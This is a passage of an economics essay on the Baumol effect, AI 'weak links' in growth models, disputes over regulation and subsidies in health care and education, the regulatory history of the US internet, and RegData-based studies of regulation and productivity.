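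Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a vast amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call the slow tasks "weak links". A hospital that could read every scan instantly would still need someone to lift patients out of bed.

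The size of the effect depends on how easily one task can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, no amount of extra scan-reading makes up for a missing nurse. At one or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how firms trade off machines against workers. If machines could do without limit the tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, output would grow by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power 0.3/0.7. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so doing all of it perfectly and at no cost would raise GDP by about 1%. Doing the same for all work that can be done remotely at a computer, about a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20%.

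That second figure is probably too low as a forecast, because the calculation holds all the other tasks fixed. Millions of office workers would need new jobs, and some would go into nursing, building or teaching and add to output there.

Computers are a good example of a weak-link economy. Their share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms now have vastly more computing power, but it has become so cheap that they spend a smaller share of their income on it.

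In the model's longer forecast, economic growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving as they have across private business. If all machines improve as fast as computers did, growth nears 10% by 2040 and accelerates without limit around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, cites 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario. It calls that figure far too low and predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

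These forecasts depend on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of each industry's work that machines did in each decade. On those estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner. Growth needs nearly every link to improve, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. If so, a government could face the risks long before the economic gains arrive.

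### What Caplan and Kling object to

Bryan Caplan, Tabarrok's colleague at George Mason University, accepts most of the book's facts but not its conclusion. In a post on Econlib, he argued that decades of government spending on schools and health care had raised demand for teachers, doctors and nurses, which raised their pay and the price of their services. He guessed that prices could fall by half or more if customers paid the whole bill themselves.

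If he is right, the evidence about rising purchases is weaker than Helland and Tabarrok suppose. In the town with ten dentists, the government offers to pay half of every bill. If the licensing board lets in one more dentist, the town gets 22,000 check-ups a year instead of 20,000, and the price might still go from $100 to $170. People would be buying more check-ups at a higher price, as the Baumol effect predicts, but the cause would be a subsidy combined with a limit on supply. The pattern counts against a pure rise in costs, but it fits both Baumol's theory and Andreessen's.

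Tabarrok pointed out to Caplan that health prices did not start rising much faster after the United States introduced Medicare, its public insurance for older people. Caplan answered that without Medicare the rise would have slowed. That is possible, but he gave no evidence that a slowdown was coming.

Caplan also complained that Helland and Tabarrok tested regulation across industries but never tested government funding. He predicted that the industries with the most government money, or the fastest growth in it, would have the largest price increases if the test gave more weight to bigger industries. He didn't run the test. Health care and education would dominate it, and both also depend heavily on skilled labour, so a positive result wouldn't separate the effect of funding from that of labour costs.

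Caplan argues that a rule can push up prices for decades without changing. Suppose a city caps rents at $500 a month in 1960, when most flats cost far less. The cap does nothing at first, but once rents reach it, landlords stop offering flats and a shortage develops. A statistician would see the shortage grow while the rule stayed the same, and might wrongly conclude that the rule didn't cause it. He thinks medical licensing has had a similar effect, because it stopped nurses and other cheaper staff from taking over more of doctors' work as doctors' pay rose.

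Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *SlateStarCodex and Caplan on 'Why Are the Prices So D\*mn High?'* (2019). He agreed that regulation probably raises prices, but said it doesn't explain why some prices rose while others fell, since most industries have plenty of rules. Governments regulate car design, fuel economy, exhaust fumes and who may sell a car, yet cars got cheaper. He accepted that an unchanging rule could raise prices but wanted a testable version of the claim. One test would compare two states that have kept different licensing rules for a long time. If Caplan is right, the gap between their prices should widen as wages rise.

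Caplan also said that letting in more foreign medical staff would cut health prices, and Tabarrok replied that immigration would make cars cheaper too. Caplan answered that limits on immigration affect labour-intensive industries most, so they amount to heavier regulation of hospitals than of car factories. He is right about the direction of the effect, and counts of federal rules by industry would leave out this kind of regulation.

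Prices at private colleges have risen about as fast as at public ones, which Helland and Tabarrok take as a sign that government isn't the cause. Caplan disputed this in another post on Econlib, arguing that few parents will pay full price for a school only slightly better than a free one, so private schools have to stay well ahead and add sports or specialist teachers whenever public schools do. The argument is plausible for schools but fits colleges less well, because public colleges charge tuition.

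Tabarrok compared cars with car repair, and shoes and clothes with shoe repair, tailoring and hairdressing. In each case the good became cheaper and the service more expensive. The economist Arnold Kling objected in *The Tabarrok rejoinder* that Americans imported few shoes or cars in 1950 and many later, but they cannot import shoe repairs. Foreign competition could explain part of the price gap without any difference in domestic productivity.

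Wages are a harder problem for the theory. In a pure Baumol effect, pay should rise in every industry with slow productivity growth, but Kling observed in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered* that this had not happened for barbers and waiters. Helland and Tabarrok's own figures support him, showing that doctors' average income tripled after inflation between 1960 and 2016, while barbers' hardly changed. Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019), by a blogger who had welcomed Helland and Tabarrok's book, also questioned its account of wages.

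Helland and Tabarrok answer that pay rose mainly for educated workers, so prices rose most in industries that have slow productivity growth and employ many such workers. Kling accepts that this fits the data better but says it is no longer just the Baumol effect. If licensing protects educated workers from competition and subsidies raise demand for them, part of what Helland and Tabarrok's book counts as labour cost results from government policy.

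Kling also reported that vets' prices have risen even faster than the price of human health care, although the government doesn't subsidise care for pets, and that health spending has grown at similar rates in most rich countries. Both facts count against his own side. The rise in vets' prices is a problem for anyone who blames subsidies alone, but it is weaker evidence against blaming licensing, because vets need licences too. Helland and Tabarrok found that vets' real incomes doubled while doctors' tripled, so subsidies or tighter limits on supply may have added to costs in human medicine.

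### Is slow productivity growth a fact of nature?

The Baumol effect explains what happens to prices when one industry improves faster than another, but not why that industry improves faster. Anyone who knows which industries will improve fastest can use the theory to predict which will get cheaper. Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen was therefore too harsh when he complained, in The Marginal Revolution Podcast's *The Baumol Effect* (2025), that people use it to explain prices after the event but can't use it to make predictions. But the theory doesn't identify the fastest-improving industries, and Helland and Tabarrok admit that economists have few general answers about why some industries improve faster than others.

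Sometimes nature clearly limits productivity growth. Strawberry yields have soared since 1950, but people still pick huckleberries in the wild because the plant has proved hard to domesticate. In other cases the customer is paying for a person's time. A massage that takes half as long is worse, whereas car buyers don't care how many hours of work went into the car.

However, many services that once needed a person no longer do. Helland and Tabarrok note that dishwashers and lawnmowers used to be people. A recording can also substitute for a live string quartet, and it costs $10 or nothing, compared with about $100 for a ticket. Daniel Hill, a reader commenting on Caplan's first Econlib post, argued that government control of schools and hospitals has prevented their equivalent of recorded music from appearing. Like Andreessen's claim about blocked technology, this is hard to check, but a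 law allowing only live music could have stopped recordings.

Helland and Tabarrok found little reason in the 139-industry comparison to think that regulation raises prices by slowing productivity, but they still expect that close study of particular rules would find important effects.

The effect of repealing a rule depends on whether the rule blocks one improvement or a series of them. Suppose a state lets nurses do some of doctors' work and the cost of a clinic visit falls by 20%. If productivity elsewhere keeps growing three percentage points a year faster than in clinics, the relative price of a visit will be back where it started in under eight years. Caplan's reform would have saved money every year, but it wouldn't have changed how fast the relative price rises. If the same rules also keep out each new machine or program as it appears, repealing them could slow that rise.

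Jones and Tonetti's model can't settle whether technology or regulation made the difference, because in it firms automate a task as soon as a machine is cheaper, and no law stops them. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and comforting a confused patient with dementia at night. All of these are difficult for robots, but many places also require electricians and teachers to be licensed.

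Tabarrok and Caplan make different predictions about AI. Tabarrok expects the long rise in service prices to reverse only when robots and AI improve productivity faster in services than in manufacturing. Caplan expects the technology to change education very little and health care only modestly, because government funding gives schools and hospitals little reason to cut costs and old rules would hinder them if they tried.

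## The argument that the internet was neither unregulated nor free of cost

A third camp, made up largely of lawyers and economists who study telecommunications, disputes that Washington mostly left the internet alone, a point on which people who credit light regulation and people who credit technology can agree. This camp argues that the federal government paid for the early network, made telephone companies carry it, and then protected online companies from lawsuits and taxes. The economist Greenstein (2011), in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*, calls the claim that government played a minimal role once the network went commercial "fatuous at best". Critics of the industry add that price and productivity figures leave out the harm online services do.

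Most of the measures below removed a rule, imposed one or gave online companies an advantage, and some did two of these at once.

| Measure | What it did | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public networks, 1969–95 | Subsidised the technology, but limited commercial use until the 1990s | Taxpayers and universities |
| Telephone equipment rules, 1968 and 1975 | Removed AT&T's ban on outside devices and imposed a duty to accept them | Telephone companies |
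| Computer Inquiries, 1966–86 | Left data services unregulated and imposed duties on telephone companies | Telephone companies |
| Exemption from access charges, 1983 | Conferred an advantage | Other telephone users |
| Telecommunications Act, 1996 | Removed barriers to competition and imposed a duty to share networks | Established local telephone companies |
| Section 230, 1996 | Conferred an advantage | People harmed by users' posts |
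| Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, 1997 | Advised against new rules, but changed no law | Nobody directly |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | Conferred an advantage | State and local governments |

### Public money

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, linked the network's first four computers in late 1969. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, took over much of the work in the 1980s. Its network, NSFNET, connected about 2,000 computers in 1986 and more than 2 million by 1993, according to NSF's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*.

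Greenstein estimates that the NSF spent about $200 million on internet technology between 1985 and 1995. That excludes universities' spending on their own equipment and DARPA's earlier spending, for which he knows of no precise estimate. The total was small compared with the industry that followed, but he doubts that private firms would have spent it. No company had a research project of similar size in the 1970s. In the late 1980s IBM and AT&T were still backing rival technologies, and AT&T did not sell internet service until 1995. NSF money also supported the research behind Mosaic, the browser Andreessen co-wrote.

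Public control also held the network back. Greenstein argues that because the NSF restricted commercial use, its managers had little idea what businesses would do with the network. When the NSF relaxed the policy in March 1991, it still admitted companies' research arms only for "open scholarly communication and research", according to Living Internet's *NSFNET*. But the NSF also prepared the network for private ownership. In the late 1980s it adopted a routing method that allowed several main networks, or backbones, to operate side by side, and in 1995 it shut down its own backbone.

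### Making telephone companies open up

In the 1990s most Americans reached the internet through a telephone line, so its growth depended on what telephone companies let their customers do. In 1959 the inventor Thomas Carter built the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to ordinary telephones. AT&T's terms of service, filed with the FCC, banned any equipment that AT&T had not supplied. Carter brought an antitrust suit, the court referred the matter to the FCC, and in 1968 the FCC struck down the ban.

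Telephone companies were slow to change their terms, so in 1975 the FCC wrote technical standards for equipment they did not supply. Customers could then plug in any device that met the standards without asking the telephone company. Oxman, an FCC lawyer, doubts in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (1999) that the internet could have developed without these standards, because people would have been unable to connect their modems.

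The FCC had also begun the Computer Inquiries in 1966, a series of proceedings to decide how to treat computer services that ran over telephone lines. It left the services unregulated. But it worried that telephone companies would favour their own data businesses, so it made them offer competitors the same lines on the same terms. Someone starting an online service in 1985 could rent lines from a telephone company that would have preferred to sell its own service.

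In 1983 the FCC gave online services a further advantage by exempting them from the per-minute charge that long-distance companies paid local telephone companies. At one cent a minute, the charge would have added $12 a month to the cost of serving a customer who spent 20 hours a month online, when a typical subscription was about $20. The FCC's order *In the Matter of Amendments of Part 69* acknowledges that the exemption left other telephone users with a disproportionate share of the network's costs. The FCC meant the exemption to be temporary, but in December 1996 it tentatively concluded that internet providers should stay exempt.

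Oxman contrasts this with Britain, where customers paid by the minute to go online and used the internet much less. The exemption cannot explain the whole gap, because British telephone companies metered all local calls, while most American households paid a flat monthly fee.

Legal scholars disagree about which of these decisions mattered most. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, credits the inquiries with contributing to the internet's success. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, thinks they get too much credit, because the FCC did not adopt the inquiries' best-known rules until 1980. He gives more weight to earlier rulings that let customers attach devices and share or resell lines. On either account, the FCC regulated the physical network firmly and left alone what travelled over it.

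Computers were subject to some rules, although Thierer describes computing as "born free". Home computer makers had to meet federal limits on radio interference, and Werbach points out in *The Federal Computer Commission* that FCC rules affect every personal computer ever made. These burdens were light compared with approval for a new drug, so Thierer's description is exaggerated but not baseless.

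### Sharing lines and shielding websites

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 extended the policy of opening up the network. It required all telecommunications carriers to connect with one another and made established local companies rent parts of their networks to competitors. Thierer counts the law as a hands-off choice because it barely mentioned the internet, but it imposed substantial duties on the companies whose lines the internet used.

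The same Act contained Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. If a customer falsely accuses a dentist of fraud in an online review, the dentist can sue the customer but not the website. If a newspaper had printed the accusation as a reader's letter, the dentist could have sued the newspaper as well. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company that removed some offensive posts could be more exposed to lawsuits than one that removed none.

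Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or copyright, but within its limits it is an exemption from general law, which is different from an absence of regulation. Without it, courts would have applied ordinary defamation law to websites and worked out the details case by case.

Congress also tried to restrict online speech in another part of the 1996 Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in June 1997 because it violated the First Amendment, so some of the freedom that online companies enjoyed came from the courts, against Congress's wishes.

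### Was there an executive order?

Five days after that ruling, the White House published the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy report. Clinton issued it with the White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), where he told the heads of federal departments and agencies that he had "approved and released a report". Will Rinehart, who admires the Framework, calls it a statement and guidance in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (2024). According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz told an audience that Clinton "signed into law an executive order" establishing a light-touch approach to the internet. The Framework was not an executive order, and presidents cannot sign executive orders into law because only Congress passes laws.

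Cruz is more accurate about the content of Clinton's memorandum, which directed agencies to avoid "new and unnecessary regulations" on internet commerce and to revise or eliminate existing rules that hindered it. Such a memorandum can guide agencies much as an executive order does, although a later president can withdraw either.

But Clinton also gave agencies 13 instructions, and several called for more government activity. He told the Commerce Secretary to seek ratification of two copyright treaties within a year. He told officials to encourage industry to adopt privacy codes, and rating and filtering systems for parents, by the same deadline. The White House's Framework also argued that online providers should be able to reach customers on "reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms", which in practice meant continuing to regulate telephone companies.

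The administration preferred self-regulation on privacy but said it would reconsider if industry failed, and warned that protecting children might require government action. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998. Kraus argues that early internet policy was not uniformly hands-off, citing that law, the Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which mixed new restrictions with new freedoms.

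The spending law that contained the children's privacy act also contained the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access and certain online sales. The tax act did not exempt goods bought online from ordinary sales tax. Many online shoppers avoided that tax because the Supreme Court had ruled in a 1992 mail-order case that states could not make a seller collect it unless the seller had a physical presence there. The Court overturned that rule in 2018.

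### What the advantages were worth

A shopper in a town with an 8% sales tax would have paid $108 for a $100 camera in a local shop and $100 from an out-of-state website. Buyers were supposed to pay the missing tax themselves, but few did. The economist Austan Goolsbee studied the effect of this difference in *In a World Without Borders* (2000), using data on about 25,000 internet users. He found that people in places with high sales taxes were significantly more likely to buy online, and estimated that applying existing sales taxes to the internet might cut the number of online buyers by up to 24%.

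That is a large effect, but much of it was probably a transfer. When a customer bought the camera online to avoid tax, a local shop lost the sale and the state lost $8. The study therefore shows that the tax rules helped online retailers grow, but it is weak evidence on whether they helped the economy. It also covers the early years of online shopping, when buyers may have been unusually alert to prices.

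Researchers have found it harder to measure the value of Section 230, because it took effect nationwide at once and left no unaffected state for comparison. The nearest evidence concerns copyright. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision could store customers' recordings on its own servers without infringing copyright, which reassured companies planning to store other people's files. Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared venture capital investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011) that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years.

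The comparison with Europe helps rule out worldwide enthusiasm for cloud computing as the cause, but it cannot rule out events that affected only one side, such as Europe's debt crisis, which began during the same period. The result is still some evidence that investors care about the risk of lawsuits. It fits the case for clear law as well as the case for little law.

The record of rules that made telephone companies share their lines fits the case against light regulation less well. DSL, an early form of broadband, ran over copper telephone lines. The FCC required telephone companies to let competitors sell DSL over part of a customer's line, but it didn't require cable companies, which also sold broadband, to share their networks. The FCC ended line sharing in early 2003 and most of the remaining access rules for DSL in 2005.

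Hazlett and Anil (2008), in *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation*, treated these changes as an experiment. By the end of 2006, DSL had about 65% more subscribers than its pre-2003 trend would have produced, a difference of eight to ten million households. That implies 20 to 25 million subscribers, compared with 12 to 15 million on the old trend.

The 65% figure depends on the assumption that DSL would have kept growing at its earlier pace. But new technologies often spread slowly and then quickly, and households were giving up dial-up in these years anyway. The timing still supports Hazlett and Anil, and cable, which had no sharing rules, shows that broadband could spread without them. According to the Cato Institute, the FCC eliminated all its major access requirements for telephone and broadband systems after a 2005 Supreme Court decision.

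These findings are compatible with Oxman's account of dial-up. Dial-up providers rented lines that telephone companies had built long before, so sharing them did little to discourage investment. DSL needed new equipment, and a company has less reason to buy equipment if its competitors can use it at a regulated price. A sharing rule can therefore help newcomers on an old network but slow construction of a new one.

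### Costs that market figures leave out

The survey that valued Facebook at about $48 a month measured how much users wanted in return for giving it up, not whether they were better off with it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested that in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited Facebook users willing to deactivate their accounts for about $100, then paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

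Participants who deactivated Facebook gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than before and asked for less money to give it up, so surveys that ask users to name a price may overstate what the service is worth to them.

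The gain in well-being was small, and it was even smaller in a later experiment by a team that included several of the same researchers. About 35,000 people took part in that experiment before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Both studies asked only a small share of users to leave, so they can't show what would happen if a whole school or town gave up social media together.

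Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues examined that possibility in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with American college students. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept using theirs. But users were willing to pay $28 on average to have everyone at their college, including themselves, deactivate. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

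Students who kept using the apps partly to avoid being left out would have preferred that nobody used them. Surveying them individually would give a value of $59 per user for a month of TikTok, even though the group as a whole would have paid to be rid of it. The network effects that make an online service valuable can also make it hard to leave. Students are heavy users and live close together, so the result may not hold for older people or for services such as search and email, where a user loses little if others don't use them.

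Lost sleep is another harm that GDP does not measure. Kraus cites a 2024 survey in which 56% of American teenagers who used social media said it hurt their sleep, and 5% said it helped. These are the teenagers' own judgments, and some teenagers would have stayed up late anyway, watching television or talking on the phone.

Fraud is easier to count in dollars than some of the internet's other harms. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024 and recorded $16.6 billion in losses, a third more than the year before. The R Street Institute cites a government estimate that the digital economy produced $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022. Reported losses were under 1% of that, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure leaves out most of what companies and households spend on protecting themselves. Some of this fraud would have happened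 by post or telephone without the internet. Fraud was already illegal, and reducing it might depend more on policing, or on requiring platforms and banks to stop it, than on new limits on launching products.

Andreessen attributes monopolies to regulation, but lightly regulated online markets have produced them too. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled almost 90% of American searches and paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Users pay nothing to search, so the harm does not appear in a consumer price index. They can instead get worse search results, or pay more for goods when sellers pass on higher advertising prices. In November 2025, however, another federal judge rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking.

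None of this evidence compares the internet with a more heavily regulated one, so it does not show how much harm tighter rules would have prevented. But it does mean the internet's economic record looks better in productivity statistics than it would in a full account of costs and benefits.

### Rules that let newcomers in

Supporters of light regulation can accept nearly all of this history and still reach the same conclusion. The equipment rules let newcomers sell modems, the line rules let them start online services, and no official decided who could launch a website. AT&T's ban on outside devices was part of a regulated monopoly's terms of service. On this view, the FCC spent the 1960s and 1970s undoing damage that earlier regulation had helped to cause.

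Oxman described his agency's policy as "unregulation" and advised it not to automatically apply old rules to new technologies. Even Blevins, who favours strong rules for today's broadband networks, thinks the threat of new competition did more than anything else to make telephone companies improve their service. According to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, the internet's backbones also connected to one another without regulation requiring it. Greenstein's history suggests a limit to that example, because the government made WorldCom sell assets when it merged with MCI, which stopped one company from owning a large part of the backbone.

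This reply is right about most of the rules, but it describes a different policy from leaving an industry alone. Carter won the right to sell his device freely nine years after inventing it. If officials had agreed not to act, AT&T would have kept its ban. Officials had to force an established company to deal with competitors it wanted to keep out, and then monitor it.

Section 230 is harder to reconcile with the argument that existing law is enough. The R Street Institute wants existing laws and the courts to deal with the harms of new technology. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, similarly argues that general law on injuries, contracts and crime is ready for whatever inventors produce. If Congress had followed this advice in 1996, websites would have been open to more lawsuits. Supporters of light regulation who credit Section 230 with the internet's success are praising a special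 exemption from general law, so they need a different argument for it.

The contrast with health care still holds, but more narrowly. Many of the rules that shaped the internet restricted established companies and made room for new ones, whereas medical licensing restricts newcomers. Comparing industries by counting their rules can miss this difference. In RegData's word counts, a rule that telephone companies must accept a competitor's modem would add as much as a rule that customers must not use one.

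## Do heavily regulated industries grow more slowly?

If light regulation explains the internet's success, productivity should grow more slowly in industries with many rules than in industries with few. Economists can test this by comparing dozens of industries at once, or by following one industry before and after a government removes its rules. Comparing only televisions with hospitals can't test it, because the two differ in so many other ways. To compare many industries, researchers need a measure of how many rules each one faces, and those in the United States often use RegData, which the Mercatus Center compiles.

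### How RegData counts rules

The Code of Federal Regulations contains the federal rules in force, and the government publishes a new edition every year. RegData's developers search each edition for "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required", and count every occurrence as one restriction.

Assigning the restrictions to industries is harder, because a single regulation can apply to many. *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2016) describes how the newer versions do it. The developers trained a program on about 24,500 official documents that they could already link to particular industries, and it learned which of 10,000 words go with which industry. The program then gives each part of the Code a probability of being relevant to each industry. If a part contains 200 restrictions and its probability is 0.9 for trucking and 0.2 for warehousing, it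 adds 180 to trucking's total and 40 to warehousing's. An industry's score for the year is its total over all parts.

The scores respond to some large changes in the law. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, found that banking's score jumped soon after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and that industries with faster-rising scores tended to add more lawyers.

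But the Code contains no state law, so the scores leave out the licences that doctors, teachers and electricians need. They also count binding words rather than money, and a programme that pays half of every patient's bill may need no more words than one that pays a tenth. The scores don't measure how much a rule costs to obey either. Davies (2014), in *Regulation and Productivity*, compares a rule requiring an extended warranty on every new car with one requiring 40 miles per gallon. Both would take about the same number of words, but the second might force a carmaker to redesign its whole range.

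Trebbi and Zhang (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, instead measured what firms spend on compliance. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the scores with pay data from about 1.2 million workplaces. Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulation-related work, including compliance with state and local rules. They also checked their measure and RegData against major changes in the rules for particular industries, and report that RegData missed several that theirs picked up. They have an interest in that result, and their measure also has gaps, since it leaves out equipment and the products that firms never launched.

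### Davies's comparison of 51 industries

Davies, an economist at Duquesne University, combined an early version of RegData with official productivity figures for 51 industries from 1997 to 2010. For each year, he ranked the industries by their RegData scores and compared how fast productivity grew the following year in the bottom and top thirds.

Output per hour grew by an average of 3.5% a year in the least regulated third of industries and 1.9% in the most regulated third. Over the whole period, the total growth was 64% and 34%. Unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) fell 4% in the least regulated third and rose 20% in the most regulated. Chance alone would produce a productivity gap that large less than 2% of the time.

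These figures support Andreessen's argument less than they appear to, because of which industries are in each group. Neither group includes hospitals or schools, because the productivity data that Davies used did not cover them. The table below gives the average number of binding words for a selection of industries, as a multiple of the average for all industries.

| Industry | Binding words (average = 1) | Place in Davies's comparison |
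|---|---|---|
| Car and parts dealers | 10.3 | Most regulated third in all 14 years |
| Trucking | 3.7 | Most regulated third in all 14 years |
| Air transport | 3.4 | Most regulated third in all 14 years |
| Repair and maintenance | 3.0 | Most regulated third in all 14 years |
| Education | 0.96 | Not included |
| Hospitals | 0.86 | Not included |
| Computer and electronics makers | 0.55 | Most regulated third in 8 years |
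| Makers of cars, aircraft and ships | 0.016 | Least regulated third in all 14 years |
| Banks and other lenders | 0.0007 | Not included |
| Doctors' offices and clinics | 0.0006 | Least regulated third in all 14 years |

Doctors' offices and clinics, the only medical providers in the comparison, count as almost unregulated, while computer makers count as heavily regulated in more than half of the years. These classifications partly reverse the contrast between heavily regulated medicine and lightly regulated computing that the comparison seems to confirm.

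Other rankings are odd too. Banks score close to zero, although a whole title of the Code covers them. Repair shops score more than three times as high as hospitals. Car repair was used earlier as an example of a service that became expensive without heavy regulation, but by this measure it would be heavily regulated.

Later versions of RegData give very different counts for the same industries. In Davies's data, airlines and truckers face about the same number of restrictions. *Regulation and the Cost of Moving Goods* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2026) uses a later version, in which air carriers face roughly a hundred times as many as truckers. Davies's version found the relevant text by searching for set terms, while the newer ones use the trained program. Because the gap depends so much on the method, any ranking of industries is doubtful.

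Young industries may both grow fast and have few rules simply because they are young. To account for this, Davies compared each industry with its own average over the period, allowing for economic growth and the cost of borrowing. A one-unit increase in the score, or about 6,100 binding words, was associated with 1.6 percentage points lower growth in output per hour the next year. He found no statistically significant link between the score and unit labour costs in this test.

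This is a better test because it removes the effect of an industry's permanent features, but its result is hard to believe as a measure of what rules do. If each unit of the score really lowered growth by 1.6 points, the rules on car dealers would be lowering their productivity growth by about 16 points a year. The test also can't remove causes that change over time. The score for oil and gas extraction rose by about one unit after 1997, but in those years rising oil prices were also leading companies to drill in harder places, which would have lowered output per hour with or without new rules.

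### The test on 139 industries

Helland and Tabarrok used a later version of RegData and official productivity accounts for 139 industries between 1987 and 2016. They first plotted the change in each industry's price against the change in its total factor productivity, and found that prices fell most where productivity rose most. Computer makers had large productivity gains and falling prices, while drug makers' productivity fell and their prices rose.

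They then plotted the same price changes against the change in each industry's regulation score and found hardly any relationship. They also tested market power, measured by the share of sales going to the four largest firms. Market power had a small effect, which disappeared when they removed tobacco and petroleum products.

They concluded that differences in productivity growth, caused mainly by technology, explain the long-run trend in prices. That is consistent with the Baumol effect.

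Both studies use RegData, but Davies mainly compared industries with many rules to industries with few, while Helland and Tabarrok compared industries whose rules multiplied to industries whose rules did not. Their chart would therefore miss the kind of harm that Caplan attributes to old medical licensing laws, which he thinks can raise prices for decades without changing. Davies's ranking could reflect that harm, but it would also reflect every other lasting difference between industries.

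Part of the close fit between prices and productivity may come from the same measurement error that affects Nordhaus's test, because the price index is used to calculate both. The chart of prices against regulation is more informative because it has no such built-in link. But random errors in RegData would make any relationship in that chart look weaker, and the disagreement between versions of RegData suggests that these errors are large.

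Productivity statistics have a further bias that affects Davies's result. A mining company that hires safety staff will produce fewer tonnes per hour worked, and any lives saved don't count as output. The figures therefore include the cost of a safety rule but leave out most of its benefit, so heavily regulated industries would look slower even if every rule were worth having.

Like RegData, both studies also leave out state law. They therefore treat as lightly regulated an industry such as hairdressing, where the main barrier is a state licence.

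### Rules and new businesses

Rules might slow an industry's growth by discouraging new firms, which often bring better methods. In American retailing in the 1990s, for example, nearly all growth in output per hour came from more productive shops replacing less productive ones. Federal rules multiplied between 1980 and the 2008 recession, and over that period newly opened workplaces fell from 13.7% to 11.7% of all American workplaces.

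Goldschlag and Tabarrok expected the rules to be largely to blame. They followed 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, comparing each industry with itself over time and adjusting for anything that affected all industries in the same year. They found no significant link between an industry's regulation score and its rate of business openings or job losses. The few significant links with job creation were mostly the opposite of what they expected, with more rules accompanying more new jobs.

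They then allowed for delays of up to two years, separated rules aimed at one industry from rules that cover many, and counted the rules on each industry's suppliers and customers. None of these changes produced the expected pattern. Openings fell in heavily and lightly regulated industries alike, so they concluded that something common to both was probably responsible.

In a comment published with the paper, the Oxford economist Beata Javorcik noted that the World Bank's indicators show American business rules staying about the same or easing slightly, while RegData shows a steep increase. In a second comment, Andreas Madestam of Stockholm University objected that new technology can change both the rules an industry needs and the number of workers it hires, a problem that comparing an industry with itself over time does not solve. He suggested studying Dodd-Frank instead, because it mainly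 affected finance and left other industries for comparison.

Bailey and Thomas had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017 with very similar data. They found that 10% more regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer new firms and 0.9% fewer new hires. In the Mercatus paper *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* (2020), Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse tried to reconcile the two findings. They ruled out differences in the data as the cause and concluded that the findings conflicted because the two teams had measured different things.

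Suppose a new rule deters one in ten people who would have started a business. If new businesses equal 4% of existing ones in one industry and 10% in another, those rates fall to 3.6% and 9%. Bailey and Thomas counted new firms, so they would find a 10% drop in both industries. Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the rate, and their method tests for a fall of the same number of percentage points in every industry. It would have more trouble detecting a fall of 0.4 points in one industry and a full point in the other.

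The explanation is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is right. Chambers and his co-authors repeated the count of new openings with five combinations of data and found a significant fall in only two. They then built their own model of the rate of openings, in which regulation accounted for most of the decline.

The key variable in that model is last year's rate of openings multiplied by the logarithm of the industry's regulation score. A 10% increase in restrictions, from 30,000 to 33,000, changes the logarithm by less than 1%, while the rate of openings can easily change by 10% from one year to the next. The variable therefore mostly follows last year's openings, and the result may have more to do with how openings rise and fall from year to year than with rules.

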